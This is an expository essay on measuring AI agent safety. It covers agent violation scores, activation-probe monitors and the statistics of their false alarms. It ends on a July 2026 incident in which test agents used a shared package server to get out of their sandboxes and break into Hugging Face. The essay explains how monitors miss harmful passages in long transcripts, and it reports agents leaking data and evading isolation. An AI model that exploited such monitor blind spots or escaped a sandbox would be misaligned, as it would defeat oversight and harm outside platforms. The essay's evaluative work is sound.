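The ranking of policies was more stable. Fan and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. Across six moderate changes to the thresholds, the average was 0.84. However, in 33 of the 90 comparisons, all of which tested a looser tilt or torque limit, no policy's score changed, so the rankings had to match. Excluding those comparisons, the average was 0.75. With a force ceiling of 500 N, the policy originally ranked safest lost first place or tied for it in all five sets of tasks.

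The same tests suggest that the severity index gives tilted loads almost no weight. Raising the tilt limit from 15° to 20° made 1.0% of the kitchen runs safe, and raising it to 30° made another 2.9% safe. That second group must have tilted by at least 20°, a depth of at least one third (5/15). Making those runs safe should have lowered the index by about 0.01, but the index fell by only 0.001.

The likely cause is how STL scores a conditional requirement. The tilt limit applies only while the robot is carrying something. The score for "if carrying, then below 15°" is the larger of two margins, one for not carrying and one for the tilt. SafeVLA-Bench scores yes-or-no conditions as plus or minus 0.5, so the combined score can't go below −0.5 even when the tilt is 15° past its limit. The depth would then be at most 0.5/15, or about 0.03. This may partly explain why π0.5 has the best severity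 index in the kitchen tasks, since tilts made up 47% of the violations in its unsafe successes.

Fan and colleagues also ran a pilot on a real robot, a low-cost SO-101 arm. It succeeded in 26 of 40 attempts to put packaged food and drinks into a box. Four of the 26 successes were unsafe (15%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 34%). In all four, the package slipped or fell early but still landed in the box, and in one the robot also moved another object.

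One of the researchers judged each run once, from video. The arm had no calibrated force sensor, so the pilot could not test whether brief, hard impacts are as common on real robots as in the simulations. Even with such a sensor, engineers would miss collisions between two objects that the robot was not holding.

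## Safety scores for software agents

A robot benchmark can take contact force directly from its simulator. A software agent that issues refunds or edits files leaves only a transcript of messages and tool calls, so someone has to judge which of them broke a rule and how serious each violation was. Many agent benchmarks omit this step and record only whether the task succeeded.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues scored 15 language models on safety, consistency, robustness and predictability, using two benchmarks. GAIA's questions require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and the team used the 165 in its validation set. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent talks to a simulated customer and can change bookings or pay refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks,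 so the team used the remaining 26. Their protocol runs every task five times.

### Violation rate times severity

A separate language model, GPT-4o, checks each transcript against a list of constraints. On τ-bench, the agent must not expose other customers' personal data, make changes nobody asked for, charge or refund the wrong amount, skip identity checks, or give in to pressure to break policy. GPT-4o also rates the severity of errors from 0 to 10. The researchers convert these ratings into weights of 0.25 (low), 0.5 (medium) and 1 (high), and give each run the weight of its worst violation.

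If $p$ is the share of runs with a violation and $\bar{w}$ is the mean weight of those runs, the safety score is

$$S = 1 - p\,\bar{w} .$$

The product $p\bar{w}$ is the worst violation in each run, averaged over all runs, with clean runs counting as zero. The Violation Severity Index for robots has the same structure.

The score still averages over runs. An agent that does high-severity harm (weight 1) in 1% of runs scores 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. An agent with a low-severity violation (weight 0.25) in 4% of runs also scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99. Over 10,000 runs, the first agent might delete 100 databases while the second puts 400 files in the wrong folder.

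The tie depends on the weights, which count one high-severity violation the same as four low-severity ones. The conversion also downgrades some ratings. In GPT-4o's instructions, a rating of 6 to 8 is "high", with exposed personal data as an example, but the researchers' scale counts that range as medium. Leaking a customer's data therefore counts half as much against an agent as destroying the data.

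Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score, which is the mean of consistency, predictability and robustness. They argue that safety violations are a "tail phenomenon" and that an average would hide the catastrophes of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. Instead, they treat any decline in safety as a breach of a hard constraint.

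### Five violations in 78 runs

The paper plots violations by severity without giving the numbers, but Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) publishes enough data to reconstruct some of them. The table below uses three HAL pages: *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Model | Task success | Runs with a violation | Mean weight | High-severity runs | Safety score |
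|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 5 of 78 | 0.60 | 1 or 2 | 0.962 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 4 of 78 | 0.625 | 1 or 2 | 0.968 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 50 of 78 | 0.70 | 20 to 30 | 0.551 |

The counts are inferences. GPT-5.5 had no violations in 0.936 of its runs, which matches 73 out of 78 (three runs per task) but no whole number out of 130 (five runs per task), so the leaderboard seems to use three runs per task. Five weights that average 0.60 must add up to 3, which is possible only with two high, one medium and two low weights, or with one high and four medium.

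Rabanser and colleagues describe high-severity violations as rare among the best models. One or two in 78 runs is a rate of 1.3% to 2.6%, so an airline with 10,000 such conversations a day would have about 130 to 260 high-severity violations. Rabanser and colleagues also say that most violations are low to moderate in severity. That may be true of GPT-5.5's five violations, but the mean severity weight for all three models is above the value for a medium violation.

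The table can't show which GPT model is safer, because their results differ by a single run. The 95% confidence intervals for their violation rates are roughly 3% to 14% and 2% to 12%, and would be wider if repeated runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome.

The leaderboard figures support the decision to keep safety separate. Adding it as a fourth component would raise GPT-5.5's overall reliability from 0.885 to 0.905, even though the model committed at least one high-severity violation in 78 runs. It would lower Claude 3 Haiku's score only from 0.70 to 0.66, although almost two-thirds of that model's runs broke a rule. But because safety is separate, a buyer who sorts the leaderboard by overall reliability sees a score of 0.70 for Claude 3 Haiku that does not reflect those violations.

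Rounding and further averaging remove more detail about failures. Princeton HAL's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)* covers 13 agents, and its figures are consistent with five runs per task. The top agent has a safety score of 1.00, but its other figures imply one medium-severity violation in 130 runs, which gives an unrounded score of 0.996. The third-ranked agent scores 0.98 with four violating runs, two of them high-severity.

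Princeton HAL's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* then combines the two benchmarks. Princeton HAL's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists scores of 0.96 on τ-bench and 1.00 on GAIA, which average to 0.98. GAIA consists mostly of factual questions and gives an agent few chances to harm a customer, so including it raises the average much as adding safe steps to a long run would.

### The worst violation in each run

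Rabanser and colleagues don't average over time within a run. One destructive action gets a weight of 1 whether the run has 10 steps or 10,000, and many small mistakes can't count for more than it does.

Like the worst-moment scores for robots, the weight does not account for repetition, so refunding the wrong amount once counts the same as doing it twenty times. It also does not account for timing, such as whether the violation came early enough for a supervisor to step in, or how long a wrongly cancelled booking stayed cancelled.

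The share of runs with a violation also rises as runs get longer, even if the agent is equally careful at every turn. Customers have good reason to care about that share, but a developer also needs the violation rate per turn to tell whether a new model is more careful or just finishes in fewer turns.

### Success on every attempt

Another way to make a benchmark stricter is to repeat each task and require every attempt to succeed. τ-bench introduced this measure, called pass^k, which is the probability that all $k$ attempts at a task succeed. (The similar-looking pass@k usually means that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds.)

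*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites a τ-bench result in which GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts at retail tasks, but succeeded in all eight attempts on only 25% of tasks. If every attempt had an independent 61% chance of success, the second figure would be about 2% ($0.61^8$), so some tasks must be much easier for GPT-4o than others. For example, the figures would fit if it always succeeded on a quarter of the tasks and succeeded 48% of the time on the rest.

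A safety metric could count the share of tasks with no violation in any of $k$ runs. If 1% of runs contain a violation and runs are independent, 92% of tasks have no violation over eight runs, and 37% have none over a hundred. As $k$ grows, the metric comes closer to a pointwise limit, which must hold at every moment of a deployment.

However, the usual version counts task success, and an agent can succeed while breaking a rule. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller volunteered a reference number. A version that counts violations still ignores severity, so a task fails whether the agent makes one minor slip in eight runs or deletes a database in every run.

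### Looking for the point of collapse

Khanal and colleagues also tried to find where in a run an agent's behaviour breaks down. They tested 10 open-weight models on 396 tasks in coding, web research and document processing. They grouped the tasks by how long a person would need, from under 5 minutes to over 2 hours. Each model attempted each task three times with each of two scaffolds, the software that connects a model to its tools, which produced 23,392 completed runs.

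With the standard scaffold, average success on a single attempt fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 52.1% on the longest. This average combines types of task with very different trends. On a score that gives partial credit, results for coding fell from 0.90 to 0.44, while those for document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

To detect a collapse, or "meltdown", they measure how varied the agent's recent tool calls are. If $p_i$ is the share of the last five calls that went to tool $i$, the entropy of the window is

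$$H(t) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i .$$

It is zero when all five calls go to one tool and rises as the agent spreads them over more tools. The Meltdown Onset Point is the first step $t$ where

$$H(t) > \theta \quad \text{and} \quad H(t) - H(t-5) > \delta .$$

The first condition looks for disorganised behaviour, and the second is supposed to require a sudden increase, so that steady exploration doesn't count.

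DeepSeek V3 had a meltdown in 19% of its runs on the longest tasks and MiniMax M2.5 in 13%, with median onsets at steps 17 and 24. No other model exceeded 4% at any task length. Yet these two models also had the highest partial-credit scores on the longest tasks, at 0.87 and 0.89. Khanal and colleagues call this a paradox and explain that stronger models attempt complex strategies that sometimes end in a meltdown, while weaker ones follow simple routines that fail without one.

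The thresholds suggest a simpler explanation, which is that ordinary competent work can count as a meltdown. Khanal and colleagues set $\theta$ to 1.711 bits. Five calls to three different tools have an entropy of at most 1.52 bits, and five calls to four tools have 1.92, so counting as a meltdown requires at least four different tools in five calls. A coding agent could reach that by listing a folder, reading a file, writing a fix, running the tests and reading the file again. The second condition would rarely rule this out, because $\delta$ is zero, so any increase in entropy over the window five steps earlier is enough.

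An agent stuck in a loop has an entropy of zero if it keeps calling the same tool. Khanal and colleagues list such loops among the signs of a meltdown. They also suggest that repeated calls to one tool push entropy over the threshold, but this is impossible under their formula. A separate rule in their test software stops a run if the agent repeats an identical call three times within six steps, but small changes to the call would evade it.

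The results for weaker models suggest the same thing. Qwen3 30B failed about two-thirds of the longest tasks, but its reported meltdown rate was 0% at every task length. Comparing the success rates of flagged and unflagged runs by the same model would help show whether the measure detects collapse or just variety.

Even an accurate meltdown detector would not measure safety, because entropy depends on which tools the agent calls, not on what the calls do. The agent that copied customer records to a public server for 12 steps would have an entropy of zero if it used one tool throughout. A window is still useful because it shows where in a run the detector fired. Khanal and colleagues propose saving the agent's progress at that point and restarting from the last verified point, though they leave testing this to future work.

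They also find that success falls faster with task length than independent errors would predict, and attribute this to earlier errors making later ones more likely. Clustering alone should have the opposite effect, because at a fixed error rate per step, clustered errors leave more runs error-free, as in the calculation of the chance of at least one violation. A more likely reason is that the error rate is higher in long tasks, either because the steps are harder or because the agent loses track of earlier work.

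### Finding the unsafe step

Measuring the worst window or the time to a violation requires identifying the steps that broke a rule. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models can do this. It has 596 transcripts, averaging 24 steps, in which nobody attacks or misleads the agent. In one, a hotel lookup times out and the agent makes up an address. The researchers created most of the unsafe transcripts by inserting one to three failures into safe synthetic ones.

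Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80.34 out of 100 at judging whether a whole run was unsafe. This score averages F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, over safe and unsafe runs. When the model also had to find the unsafe steps and assign each to one of five failure categories, its F1 score was 45.88. With twelve narrower types, it was 36.07, and no other model reached 37.

Part of the drop comes from naming the failure rather than finding it. But the test accepts any location within three steps of the right one. That range covers seven steps, or 29% of an average run, so a random guess at the location would often be accepted.

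The transcripts may also be less ambiguous than real ones. Three people reviewed 1,147 candidates, and all three agreed on whether to accept or reject a candidate in only 71% of cases. Wang and colleagues kept only the transcripts that all three accepted, which makes the labels more reliable but removes many of the ambiguous cases that a deployed agent would produce.

A language-model judge can currently measure a run-level violation rate much more reliably than a worst-window score. When the environment logs the relevant event, such as a deleted file or a refund above a set amount, developers can compute step-level measures without the judge.

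### Reporting by step and by run

Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey of agent safety and security, recommend measuring the process as well as the outcome, for instance by reporting how often an agent violates constraints. How to count violations still makes a large difference. Suppose two agents each complete 1,000 runs of 100 steps:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
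|---|---|---|
| Violating steps | 200 of 100,000 | 200 of 100,000 |
| Runs with a violation | 200 (20%) | 10 (1%) |
| Violating steps per affected run | 1 | 20 |
| Weights of violating steps | 200 low | 190 low, 10 high |
| First violation in affected runs | Step 80 | Step 5 |
| Safety score | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Both agents violate a rule on 0.2% of steps. Agent B has the lower run-level violation rate and the better safety score, but only B causes high-severity harm, once in each of its 10 bad runs. A histogram of step severities shows those 10 steps. A histogram of violating steps per run would show that B's violations are concentrated in a few runs, which an engineer could read in full.

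Time to first violation shows how soon someone would need to intervene. If a person reviews the agent's work every 50 steps, B can continue for 45 steps after its first violation before anyone looks, and A can continue for 20.

The calculation of time to first violation has to include runs without violations. If the developer counts only the affected runs, Agent B's median is 5 steps, which suggests that the agent usually fails almost at once, even though 99% of its runs finish without a violation. A survival curve avoids this by plotting the share of runs with no violation by each step. B's curve drops from 100% to 99% at step 5 and stays there, while A's drops to 80% at step 80.

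When runs vary in length, the curve should count each clean run only up to the step where it ended. Otherwise an agent that gives up early would seem to have stayed safe for longer than it did.

### How many runs a rare violation needs

If each run independently has probability $q$ of a violation, the probability of no violations in $n$ runs is $(1-q)^n$. A developer who sees no violations can rule out, with 95% confidence, any $q$ that makes this probability less than 0.05. This puts an upper limit of about $3/n$ on $q$.

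| Violation rate to rule out | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million |

A perfect record over the leaderboard's 78 runs would therefore rule out only failure rates above about 3.8%. Comparing two agents with failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 2 in 1,000 would take about 23,500 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This kind of testing could not come close to confirming aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

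Computing costs are a smaller obstacle than you might expect from these numbers. Khanal and colleagues paid about half a cent or less per run, so 30,000 runs would cost at most about $150. Stronger models and longer tasks would cost much more.

A shortage of different tasks is harder to fix. If an agent always behaves the same way on a given task, five runs of 26 tasks give only 26 independent observations, and a perfect record rules out only failure rates above 11%. Running the same tasks thousands of times would measure the risk on those tasks precisely but would provide little information about requests that the benchmark doesn't contain. Jones and colleagues therefore extrapolated from the riskiest queries instead of waiting for a failure.

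### When the judge is wrong

Even with enough runs, the judge's errors can outnumber rare violations. Suppose a judge flags 85% of unsafe runs and clears 85% of safe ones. On HINTBench's synthetic transcripts, 75% of which are unsafe, 94% of the runs the judge flags would be unsafe. If only 1% of runs are unsafe, as might happen in deployment, only 5% of flagged runs would be.

The measured rate would then barely reflect real improvement. If 1% of runs were unsafe, this judge would flag 15.7% of all runs. If the developer cut unsafe runs to 0.1%, the judge would still flag 15.1%.

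People can correct many of these errors by reading the flagged runs. For GPT-5.5 on τ-bench, that means reading five transcripts, and changing a single verdict could alter the count of high-severity violations by half or more. Reviewers also need to read a random sample of the unflagged runs, where the judge may have missed violations.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their judge has reliability problems of its own, and they plan to develop safety measures that people have validated. Some of the apparent danger may have come from faulty tasks in τ-bench, since removing them improved the safety scores of almost all the models.

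### The case for one number

A buyer choosing among 15 models can compare single scores more easily than histograms. A single score also makes it harder for a developer to advertise whichever measure looks best. The safety score works reasonably well for frequent violations, and it clearly separates Claude 3 Haiku from the GPT-5 models.

Incorrect charges and refunds are the most common violation on τ-bench, and an airline can add them up in dollars and usually correct them. The average loss per conversation is a better measure of these errors than a severity weight.

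Leaked personal data has no such price. For harms like this, a leaderboard could rank models first by the share of runs with a high-severity violation, along with its confidence interval, and use the average only to break ties. On the published data, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 would tie or differ by one run, which is too little evidence to put either first.

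## Monitors that score long transcripts

The GPT-4o judge on τ-bench reads each transcript after the run ends. Using a second, equally capable model to check every conversation as it happens could double the cost of the service. AI companies therefore also use probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. The model computes these numbers anyway, so a probe adds almost nothing to the cost. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring.

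A probe can score every token (a word or part of a word), but the company needs one decision about the whole conversation, so some rule has to combine the scores. In a long conversation, that rule can matter more than the probe's accuracy on any single token.

### Fifty tokens in 100,000

Suppose a probe scores a transcript of 100,000 tokens. It gives 0.9 to each of 50 consecutive tokens in which the model helps with something harmful, and 0.02 to each of the other tokens. A second transcript is harmless, but the probe gives one of its tokens a score of 0.95.

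| Rule | Entirely ordinary | 50 harmful tokens | One stray token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | 0.0200 | 0.0204 | 0.0200 |
| Highest 1,000-token mean | 0.02 | 0.064 | 0.021 |
| Highest 40-token mean | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.043 |
| Highest 10-token mean | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Maximum | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The harmful passage raises the mean by only 0.0004, which is probably less than the difference between two harmless conversations on different topics. The maximum detects the passage but scores the stray token higher. Only the short windows clearly separate the two transcripts.

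### Four ways to combine the scores

Kramár, Engels and colleagues compared such rules at Google DeepMind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Their probes use activations from a layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in its prompts.

The simplest probe multiplies the activations $x_j$ of each token by a learned vector $u$ and takes the mean over all $n$ tokens:

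$$f_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} u \cdot x_j .$$

An attention probe takes a weighted average instead. A small neural network first turns each token's activations into a vector $y_j$. The probe has several heads, and each head $h$ has one learned vector, $v_h$, for scoring tokens and another, $q_h$, for weighting them:

$$f_{\text{attention}} = \sum_h \frac{\sum_j e^{q_h \cdot y_j}\,(v_h \cdot y_j)}{\sum_j e^{q_h \cdot y_j}} .$$

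These exponential weights, called softmax weights, let a few relevant tokens count for much more than the rest. MultiMax, which Kramár and colleagues introduced, drops the weights and keeps only the highest score from each head:

$$f_{\text{MultiMax}} = \sum_h \max_j \,(v_h \cdot y_j) .$$

The fourth rule is a worst window. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, were apparently the first to use it for probes, although other text classifiers had long taken maxima over local windows. If $s_j$ is the score of token $j$, their version is

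$$f_{\text{rolling}} = \max_t \; \frac{1}{w}\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} s_j ,$$

with a window $w$ of 40 tokens. Kramár and colleagues shortened the window to 10 tokens and used attention weights inside it. For one head, with $a_j = e^{q \cdot y_j}$, the score is

$$\max_t \; \frac{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} a_j\,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} a_j} .$$

They also tested an exponential moving average, which they credit to Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. It updates a single stored number at each token,

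$$E_j = \alpha s_j + (1-\alpha)E_{j-1},$$

and the verdict depends on the highest value it reaches. Kramár and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5, so a lone spike still counts at half its height.

### From short prompts to long ones

Training on long prompts took 22 times the resources of training on short ones, because the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory. Kramár and colleagues therefore used short prompts to train most of their probes and to choose the alarm thresholds. They then tested the probes on prompts containing whole code repositories. The harmless prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

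| How the probe combines scores | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% |
| Highest exponential average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% |
| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.76% | 15.31% | 0.4% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 0.0% |
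| Attention in training, MultiMax in testing | 1.88% | 43.97% | 8.35% | 0.0% |
| Highest rolling mean, with attention | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |

On short prompts, the choice of rule makes only a modest difference. On long prompts, the two averages miss nearly every attack, while the maxima catch nearly all of them but raise many false alarms. The rolling mean is the only rule in the table that keeps both misses and false alarms low, and Kramár and colleagues chose it for their further experiments. The long-attack percentages are all consistent with a test set of 231 prompts, so the rolling mean missed about seven.

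In Kramár and colleagues' tests, the softmax-weighted attention probe flagged none of the long harmless prompts and missed 87.88% of the long attacks. These results contradict their statement that softmax weighting triggers too often on long contexts. The overtriggering appears when they train a probe with softmax weights but test it with a maximum.

Dilution explains the missed attacks. If each of the 50 harmful tokens gets 100 times the weight of an ordinary token, they have 84% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt, and the prompt scores 0.76. In the 100,000-token transcript, they have less than 5%, and the score is 0.06. Training only on short prompts does not push a probe to learn the far more extreme weights that a long one needs. When Kramár and colleagues included long prompts in training, the attention probe missed only 1.34% of long attacks.

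MultiMax has the opposite problem. Each head takes its highest score from anywhere in the prompt, and the probe adds these scores even if they come from unrelated places. Lengthening a prompt can raise these maxima but not lower them. Having more heads adds more maxima to the sum, which may be why the 20-head version flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

A single summary figure can also hide the missed attacks. Kramár and colleagues rank their classifiers by a weighted average of nine error rates, in which false alarms on ordinary prompts count most. The attention probe missed 92% of long attacks and the rolling mean missed 10%, but under an earlier set of weights their average errors were 0.94% and 0.88%. (Applying the stated weights to the nine published rates gives 2.1% and 1.6%, which is still a small gap.) The researchers later gave missed attacks five times as much weight.

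### When the evidence is spread out

The rolling mean did worse in the study that introduced it. McKenzie and colleagues wanted to detect high-stakes conversations, such as those where someone asks for medical or investment advice. Attention, a softmax-weighted average and the plain mean performed best. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes often depend on the whole conversation, and a rule that keeps only the highest window discards most of it. The maximum and the rolling mean came close to the averages only on a set of medical dialogues, where a few specific words may have been enough to show the stakes.

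Kramár and colleagues also tested their probes on public datasets whose test texts resembled the training texts, and the attention probe did slightly better than the rolling mean on these. An average is therefore a reasonable choice when the evidence is spread through the text and the monitored texts are about as long as the training texts.

### Smoothing scores during a reply

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a probe that checks conversations with Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It has to work while Claude is still writing. In training, they average the probe's raw scores, called logits, over the latest 16 tokens:

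$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k} .$$

Without this step, one token with a misleadingly high score could flag a whole exchange. In use, an exponential average replaces the window because it needs only one stored number. An exponential average with $\alpha$ near 0.12 has the same average delay as a 16-token window, but the Gemini experiments used an $\alpha$ of 0.5, which corresponds to a window of only three tokens. The shorter window may explain some of the false alarms in the Gemini results.

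The probe acts as soon as the smoothed score crosses the threshold, so the verdict depends on the highest smoothed score so far, even though it never calculates a maximum over the whole reply.

Training such a probe is awkward because each label covers a whole exchange. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the score for that paragraph towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the error at each token by

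$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. With $\tau = 1$, a token with a smoothed score of +4 has about 3,000 times the weight of one at −4. Fifty tokens at +4 would have 60% of the weight in a 100,000-token exchange where all the others were at −4. In a harmful exchange, the harmless opening then hardly affects training. In a harmless exchange, most of the weight falls on the tokens closest to causing a false alarm. The probe performed best with both the smoothing and the weighting.

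A high score from the probe sends the exchange to a larger classifier rather than blocking the reply outright, and the final score combines the scores from both. In a month-long trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Roughly one in 110 of the exchanges sent to the larger classifier was therefore flagged.

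### Labelling parts of an agent's run

An agent's run may contain a harmful request, a refusal and then hours of legitimate work, so one label for the whole run gives a probe little information about where the harm is. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) used a language model to divide agent traces into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and label each chunk harmful or harmless. They trained probes on about a million labelled chunks, using the activations of Reflection AI's model Beam. The median test trace had 19,200 tokens, and the longest had 221,100.

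Their main probe, Iris, combines scores with a small recurrent network called a minGRU. The network keeps a memory $m_t$ of 128 numbers and updates it at each token:

$$m_t = (1-g_t)\,m_{t-1} + g_t\,c_t ,$$

where $c_t$ is new information from the current token and the multiplication is separate for each number. This is an exponential average in which the fixed $\alpha$ has become $g_t$, which the network calculates from the token. Training can therefore produce a memory that holds some evidence for a long time and quickly replaces the rest. Iris needs no separate smoothing window.

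Alfano and colleagues compared six kinds of probe, along with general-purpose language models that read the text. They set each threshold so that at most 5% of harmless validation traces had any flagged chunk. The table includes one of the language models, Kimi K3.

| Monitor | Harmful chunks caught | Harmful traces caught | Harmless traces flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| minGRU (Iris) | 93.1% | 94.1% | 5.44% |
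| Mamba-2, another recurrent network | 93.3% | 94.7% | 6.25% |
| Local attention with minGRU memory | 94.2% | 94.8% | 6.28% |
| Attention over all earlier tokens | 95.5% | 94.8% | 5.67% |
| Attention with fixed weighting vectors | 88.4% | 93.0% | 6.02% |
| No memory, each token separately | 83.3% | 92.7% | 5.27% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.7% | 92.6% | 5.85% |

The seven monitors look almost the same when judged by whole traces, but differ much more when judged by chunks. This is because one correct alarm is enough to catch a trace, even if the monitor misses every other harmful action in it. Three probes caught more harmful chunks than Iris, but they also flagged more harmless ones.

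The training labels matter as much as the network. Alfano and colleagues trained minGRUs of the same kind, some with a label for each chunk of a trace and others with one label for the whole trace. They scored both versions on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, counting only thresholds with at most 10% false alarms. In one matched pair, chunk labels raised the score for locating harmful requests from 0.64 to 0.90. Whole-trace labels were slightly better for deciding whether a trace contained any harm, at 0.958 against 0.947.

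Even a correct verdict on a trace can come too late. Of the 2,828 harmful traces in the test, Iris first raised an alarm before the first harmful chunk in 279, during it in 1,586, after it in 795, and not at all in 168. So it caught 94% of harmful traces, but only 66% by the end of the first harmful chunk. Some of the early alarms may have been false. Others may have caught harm that the labelling model missed, since Alfano and colleagues found apparent harm in many of the flagged chunks labelled harmless.

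### False alarms and the length of the record

Any rule that scores a transcript by its highest-scoring window is more likely to trigger a false alarm on a longer transcript, just as a longer run is more likely to contain a violation. If each window independently has a false-alarm chance $p$ of $10^{-5}$, then 9.5% of harmless transcripts with 10,000 windows will trigger at least one false alarm. To keep the false-alarm chance at 1% per transcript, $p$ must be almost inversely proportional to the number of windows.

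The table's thresholds are in standard deviations above a window's usual score, assuming that scores are normally distributed around that level. The last column gives the chance of catching a harmful window whose average score is five standard deviations above the usual score.

| Independent windows | False alarms per transcript at $p = 10^{-5}$ | Threshold for 1% per transcript | Harmful window caught at that threshold |
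|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 3.7 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 4.3 | 77% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 4.8 | 60% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 5.2 | 42% |

The threshold rises slowly, but the monitor still loses much of its ability to catch the same passage.

A rolling mean makes the calculation harder because its windows overlap. A 100,000-token transcript contains 10,000 separate 10-token windows, but 99,991 overlapping ones if the window moves one token at a time. Neighbouring windows share nine of their ten tokens, so their false alarms tend to occur together.

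Scan statistics is the branch of probability that deals with the highest total in a moving window. Let $Q_2$ and $Q_3$ be the chances of no false alarm in records two and three windows long. For a record of $T$ tokens, a standard approximation is

$$P(\text{no false alarm}) \approx Q_2\left(\frac{Q_3}{Q_2}\right)^{T/w-2} .$$

The chance of no alarm shrinks by the same factor with each additional window's length of text. If token scores are independent and normally distributed, with the same $p$ of $10^{-5}$ at each position, about 47% of harmless 100,000-token transcripts would trigger an alarm, compared with 9.5% in the calculation with 10,000 separate windows.

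Scores in real text aren't independent. False alarms tend to cluster, so fewer transcripts contain one. In Alfano and colleagues' tests, Iris flagged 0.80% of chunks in entirely harmless traces, and their other figures imply that these traces had about 13 chunks each. If the false alarms had been independent, about 10% of the traces would have contained at least one, but only 5.44% did.

The type of work can matter more than its length. At the same thresholds, Iris raised a false alarm on only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, some as long as a million tokens. Alfano and colleagues had set those thresholds on traces that included harmless cybersecurity work, which is much harder to tell apart from misuse. A developer therefore needs harmless transcripts that match the monitored work in type as well as length. Estimating a 1% threshold directly takes many transcripts, since even 800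 long ones contain only eight in the top 1%.

The final length of a live session is unknown. One solution is to allow window $i$ a false-alarm chance of $0.01/(i(i+1))$. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 1% however long the session lasts, whether or not the windows' scores are independent. But the 10,000th window would need a score about 6.4 standard deviations above normal to raise an alarm, so the monitor would become much less sensitive to harm late in a session.

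Raising the threshold with length also means that the same 50 tokens could trigger an alarm in a short chat but not in a long agent run, though they do the same harm in both. This may be acceptable if an alarm ends the user's session, because a false alarm could destroy hours of work. If an alarm only triggers a second check, a fixed threshold makes more sense. False alarms then increase with the amount of text, and the developer needs more computing time to check them.

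A second check with an expensive classifier can be affordable if it runs on only a small share of prompts. Kramár and colleagues sent Gemini 2.5 Flash only the prompts with uncertain probe scores, which were fewer than 10% of the total. The combination had a lower estimated error than the probe or Gemini alone, although the error bars were wide.

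## The July 2026 OpenAI agent intrusion

A monitor can only catch problems in the runs it covers. In July 2026, AI agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. At the time, OpenAI's monitoring of agents' written reasoning focused on internal coding work. The company linked its agents to the break-in a week after it ended.

Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August: a technical report from OpenAI and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt. The three investigators work for METR and for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files. They had to leave most of the reading to other AI agents, which made mistakes, so many of their counts are approximate.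 OpenAI chose the period they examined, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact their text.

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a secret string. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and was supposed to have no contact with the other agents or the open internet. But the sandboxes shared a server, Artifactory, from which agents could install software packages.

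### Two months of signals

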